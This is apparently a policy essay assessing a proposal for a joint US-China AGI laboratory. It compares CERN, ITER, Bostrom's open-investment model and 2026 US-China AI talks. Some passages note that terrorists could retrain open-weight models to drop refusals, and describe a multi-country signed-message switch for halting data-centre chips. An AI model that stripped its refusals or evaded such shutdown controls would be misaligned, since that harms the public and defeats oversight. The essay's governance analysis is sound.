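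Graylin's best-known proposal on income is the "GI Bill for the AI age". The original GI Bill was a 1944 US law for veterans returning from the Second World War. Academic English UK lists its benefits as free education, medical care and zero-interest loans, although the loans did carry interest and were guaranteed by the government. Graylin wants similar support for people who lose their jobs to AI. He argues that earlier industrial revolutions took 40 to 80 years and this one will take five to ten, which is too fast for society to adjust without help.

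The speed of the transition is a good reason to help workers, but it also makes retraining a less reliable way to help them. A worker who spends three years retraining would miss between 30% and 60% of the transition, and might return to find that AI also does the new job. Veterans went back to an economy that needed them, but if AGI can replace the average white-collar worker, as Graylin expects, there may be far fewer jobs to retrain for, and a basic income becomes more important.

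Greenwood calls his version a "universal basic income for innovation" (UBII) and lists it among the essay's domestic policies. The name suggests money that lets people try new things without fear of poverty, but the summary doesn't explain it. Graylin's own later account combines the income with public services and sounds more like a guarantee of basic needs. He has not given an amount or said which taxes would pay for it.

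The basic income is domestic, and the GI Bill appears to be as well, since Graylin took it from a national law and hasn't said that it would cover workers abroad. The one clearly international part is his Marshall Plan for developing countries, which he has described only briefly. Academic English UK asks its students who should pay for the safety net, given that automation will affect billions of people, not just one nation's citizens. Graylin hasn't answered this question.

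The joint project could not easily share income, because a laboratory that gives its model away has little revenue. The profits would go to the companies that adapted the model, and mostly to the governments that could tax them. A country without such companies would get the model but no tax revenue from those profits. In another essay that Greenwood summarises, Anna Yelizarova proposes addressing this with a worldwide fund that would hold shares in AI companies, or receive taxes on their profits, and make regular payments to people everywhere. Paying everyone on Earth $1,000 a year would cost more than $8 trillion, compared with about $340 billion for the United States alone. Graylin's laboratory would need a similar arrangement to share income as widely as he wants to share access.

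### Two other designs

Miles Brundage's single civilian project is the closest to Graylin's in scale. Brundage compares AI development today to a world in which one person makes each building. He is concerned with how well developers build AI, whereas Graylin talks more about the waste of building it a hundred times. Brundage says the project is one version of a CERN for AI that appeals to him, but he isn't sure it is the right overall plan.

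Security is one of the project's stated purposes, but it could conflict with the openness Graylin wants. To protect a dangerous model from theft, a laboratory has to restrict who can copy its weights, which open science would share freely. The project could keep the weights on its own machines and let companies adapt and sell the model from there. But it could then cut off any company's access, and outside scientists couldn't examine the weights directly. Graylin would have to decide how much openness he was willing to give up for security.

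Brundage's short definition refers to "many countries" without specifying whether China is included. Including China makes little sense if the project must protect its work from the Chinese government, but a project meant to serve the global interest can hardly leave out a country with more than a sixth of the world's people. Graylin would include China, so he would have to show how the laboratory could be secure with China as a member.

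The think tank ICFG, since renamed the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argued that competing in large general-purpose models costs too much for any single European government or company. Its European plan, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes an institution with tiered membership and a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is roughly €10 billion to €12 billion a year, a little over 1% of what Graylin says the United States spends. At the prices he quotes, the whole sum would not quite buy one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, though it would still be a great deal of public money for one laboratory.

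A European laboratory also has an easier choice of legal form because it can be set up under EU law, which already provides courts, auditors and a procedure for settling disputes. The EU runs its supercomputing programme through a "joint undertaking", a legal partnership that can include governments and companies. No comparable legal system covers both the United States and China. Graylin's project would need a new treaty, or a contract between laboratories that their governments agreed not to obstruct. A treaty would be slow, and a contract would be reliable only while the governments continued to allow it.

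The European plan conflicts with Graylin's aims more directly than Brundage's does. It would add another competitor to the race, create a kind of sovereign AI for a continent, and have no natural place for China as a full member.

Tiered membership could still be useful to Graylin because it separates paying, voting, handling the model weights and receiving the results. A global project could start by admitting China to its safety research and published work, while keeping the weights among a smaller group. Washington might find that easier to accept. But Chinese laboratories would then have strong reason to keep training their own frontier models, and American laboratories to stay ahead of them.

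## Could rival powers build it together and keep it secure?

### AGI is not particle physics

Unlike CERN's discoveries, AGI would be useful to armies and companies, so each government would have reason to keep the best of it for itself. Graylin has not answered this objection directly, but one of his precedents, the fusion project ITER, is a partial answer. Cheap fusion power would be very valuable, and ITER's seven members are the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine in 2022.

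ITER goes back to the 1985 Geneva summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed joint work on fusion. Goldstein and Salib describe another conversation from that summit, in which Reagan asked whether the two countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed. The members signed the ITER agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on in about 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor won't run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

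A joint AI project would avoid some of this delay because it would use data centres, which already work. ITER's members mostly contribute parts instead of money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them, and parts from three continents then have to fit together. But politics also delayed ITER. The United States left in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, and the members took until 2005 to choose a French site over a Japanese one. An AI project that spent two years arguing about its site would fall far behind AI companies.

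ITER has also never required members to give up their own fusion research. China is building an experimental reactor at Hefei, and American investors have put billions of dollars into private fusion companies. Rivals can evidently run a laboratory together while competing, but Graylin's project would save money only if they stopped competing.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the value of AI is a reason to share it. Nuclear disarmament has an immediate reward, because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses and hospitals. A country that stopped developing AI would lose cures, inventions and income, so they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader can let its rival catch up at any time by handing over a copy. This is a good reason to prefer a joint laboratory to a ban, but it won't persuade a government that hopes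 to use its lead, because sharing would end that lead.

### Could a member build a better model in secret?

A country could promise to share its models, then secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that both governments know they have the best model available. They suggest merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. The merged laboratory would offer the highest pay, and both governments would put their AI investments into it until it had more compute than any other laboratory in the world.

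OpenSeek would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally. Otherwise, one might be able to run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

The weakness of this plan is that a secret laboratory could start with the joint model, which its government would already have, and improve it. Graylin's rule of thumb, that ten times the compute halves a model's error rate, gives a rough idea of the gain. If the rule holds for extra training, a member that secretly added 10% to the joint model's training compute would reduce the model's error rate by about 3%. To reduce it by 19%, the member would have to hide as much compute as the joint project had used. So a member that cheated with compute alone would either gain little or run a high risk of discovery.

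It would be easier to cheat with ideas than with chips. Graylin says small code changes can bring a five- or tenfold gain. A researcher who found one could take it to a secret laboratory in their home country, and an inspector counting chips would not detect it.

Goldstein and Salib do not describe an inspection scheme. At a minimum, each government would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and whether they were training a large model. It would also want to know where the other country's best researchers worked.

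China's growing supply of Huawei chips makes this harder, because the United States cannot count them from American sales records. A Chinese food-delivery company trained a large model on 50,000 of these chips and released it "with no notice", as Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations, although the company wasn't trying to hide. If each chip and its cooling drew 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, the cluster would need 50 to 75 megawatts, far less than the gigawatt sites that American companies are building.

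Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice. A monopoly would simplify inspection because any large training run outside the project would break the rules. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a permitted laboratory had secretly moved ahead. But governments would first have to close their own frontier laboratories or absorb them into the project.

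### What would the companies and their investors get?

A joint project would require companies to give up the lead their investors have paid for. Under Graylin's proposal, companies could build businesses by adapting the shared model, but this is worth less to the leading ones than owning the best model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI with one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them.

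In one version, a single American company develops AGI. Foreigners, including those from rival powers, may invest, perhaps with each country's investors limited to 20% of the shares. The US government can still block an unsafe model, but promises not to nationalise the company or make foreign shareholders sell. Bostrom expects powerful people in many countries would then want to protect the company's property, and rival governments would have a little less reason to race against it.

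He also argues that this would be fairer than a nationalised American project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom puts the coefficient for global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom suggests that the company could issue shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, each with a thousand votes, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A country with 20% of the shares would have less than 2%. Bostrom gives his numbers only as examples and would like votes to be widely spread, but the founders might not agree.

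The American government could also stop the company from selling its best models abroad. Bostrom accepts that rivals would therefore keep their own AGI projects for now, though perhaps with less urgency. He concedes that a jointly run project might reassure them more, but he thinks the United States and China are far from closing their national projects to join one. He also doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets.

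Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo". It would be easier to start than Graylin's, but it would leave the race mostly as it is.

### Arming rivals and criminals

Anything a shared laboratory gave China's hospitals would also reach China's armed forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends keeping American technology and resources out of Chinese AI development and preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Yet CNAS agrees with Graylin that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and power.

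Graylin's view that China is concentrating on putting AI to use quickly could count against sharing a model. If both countries had the same model, the one that put it to use faster would gain more, so by his own account sharing might help China more than the United States. He could reply that Americans would still be better off than they are now, but a government that cares about its position relative to China might refuse the deal anyway.

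Graylin doubts that companies can keep their software secret for long, saying the leading laboratories are "leaking their own code every month or so". Rivals can also train their own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, which doesn't require stealing the weights. If China will get most of the technology within months, the United States gives up less by sharing it. But a leak of code need not include the weights, and the frequent leaks also suggest that a joint laboratory might struggle to protect whatever it wanted to keep secret.

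Graylin worries more about terrorists and criminals than about governments, which fear retaliation. Terrorists may welcome retaliation, and hackers can exploit a newly found flaw before anyone repairs it. He puts the chance that such people will use AI to cause instability at 100%, and considers an AI takeover much less likely. He is probably right about which is more likely, but a small chance of losing control of AGI could still matter more than the certainty that banks will be hacked.

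Graylin's fear of terrorists is in tension with his praise of open models. Terrorists could retrain an open-weight model to answer requests it used to refuse, and nobody could recall the model once it was released. If the joint laboratory released AGI with open weights, terrorists, the people Graylin fears most, could do the same with it.

Graylin proposes releasing models but keeping dangerous data in the national laboratories. He points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has only 93 million weights and runs on his laptop. He argues that people who want to design harmful proteins already have the tools but lack the "signatures and the recipes" in the dangerous data.

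This division makes sense for nuclear and biological weapons, where much of the knowledge comes from rare and expensive experiments. It is less useful against hacking, because a model can learn to find flaws from ordinary software, which nobody can restrict. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing recipes. So Graylin's position is reasonable for many of today's models but hard to defend for AGI. He has not said at what point he would stop releasing the weights.

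China might stop releasing open models first. Graylin says Chinese officials rebuked Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, for releasing such a good model to everyone, but changed their minds when the world liked it. ByteDance and Tencent have already closed some or all of their models.

If the project had a single site, one spy could reach all its chips, weights and researchers, one missile could destroy them, and the host government could seize them. Graylin's linked data centres would avoid this, but each would hold a copy of the weights. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a leak each year, 20 sites would have a 33% chance of at least one leak a year.

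Bostrom describes a way to limit the host's power. Each member country holds a secret key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the chips keep running only if enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the project. The method works less well with two countries, because either each can stop the chips alone or neither can. It also doesn't prevent someone from running a copy of the weights on other machines.

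### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 talking about AI, while Washington accused Chinese companies of stealing American AI. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping still told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

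Later that month, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not mean the talks are about ASI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

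Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the same article.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that the United States had meanwhile imposed new restrictions on AI chips. Pooling data centres with China would mean reversing that policy, and Trump would have to explain why he was sharing models with companies his government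 accuses of taking them.

China has its own plan for international cooperation. In July 2026, 29 countries met in Shanghai to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China leads. The organization could give smaller countries a say in AI policy and access to Chinese technology. But the United States is unlikely to join a body led by China, and Graylin's project needs both countries. In Shenzhen, Trump was still opposing global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

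### Would small steps lead to a joint laboratory?

Graylin's safety measures are much closer than his laboratory to what the two governments are already discussing. The incident channel resembles his hotline, though it would need people who answer it and have the authority to act.

Sharing information about threats would be harder. Intelligence agencies collect security holes in other countries' systems for spying and sabotage, and a warning about one may reveal how the agency found it. Because the sender would give something up with each warning, a warning would be better evidence of good faith than a statement at a summit.

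Graylin says almost all the machines that synthesise viruses and proteins come from China or the United States. Under his third measure, manufacturers would program these machines to refuse anything that matched a shared list of dangerous signatures. This could stop a terrorist who had already designed a virus with an open model, so it would make Graylin's support for open models easier to defend. The list would need protection, since a terrorist could also use it to choose what to make, and both countries would have to deal with older machines that don't check it.

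In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends similarly modest cooperation, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange warnings and methods for testing dangerous abilities. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Sheehan says none of this requires trust, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

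That makes his plan realistic, but the plan could succeed for years without bringing a joint laboratory any closer. Officials would learn how seriously the other side took the risks, which might make later agreements easier, but not whether it was secretly training a model.

The Cold War offers some guide to what might follow, because small steps between the United States and the Soviet Union led to larger ones, though slowly. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. In 1987, 24 years after the hotline, they signed a treaty that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. They never built nuclear weapons together, and Russia joined the Space Station project only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

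Inspection is also the main thing a joint AI laboratory would need from earlier agreements. None of Graylin's three safety measures would let foreign inspectors into American or Chinese data centres. His proposed IAEA for AI might, so it would be a more useful step towards the laboratory.
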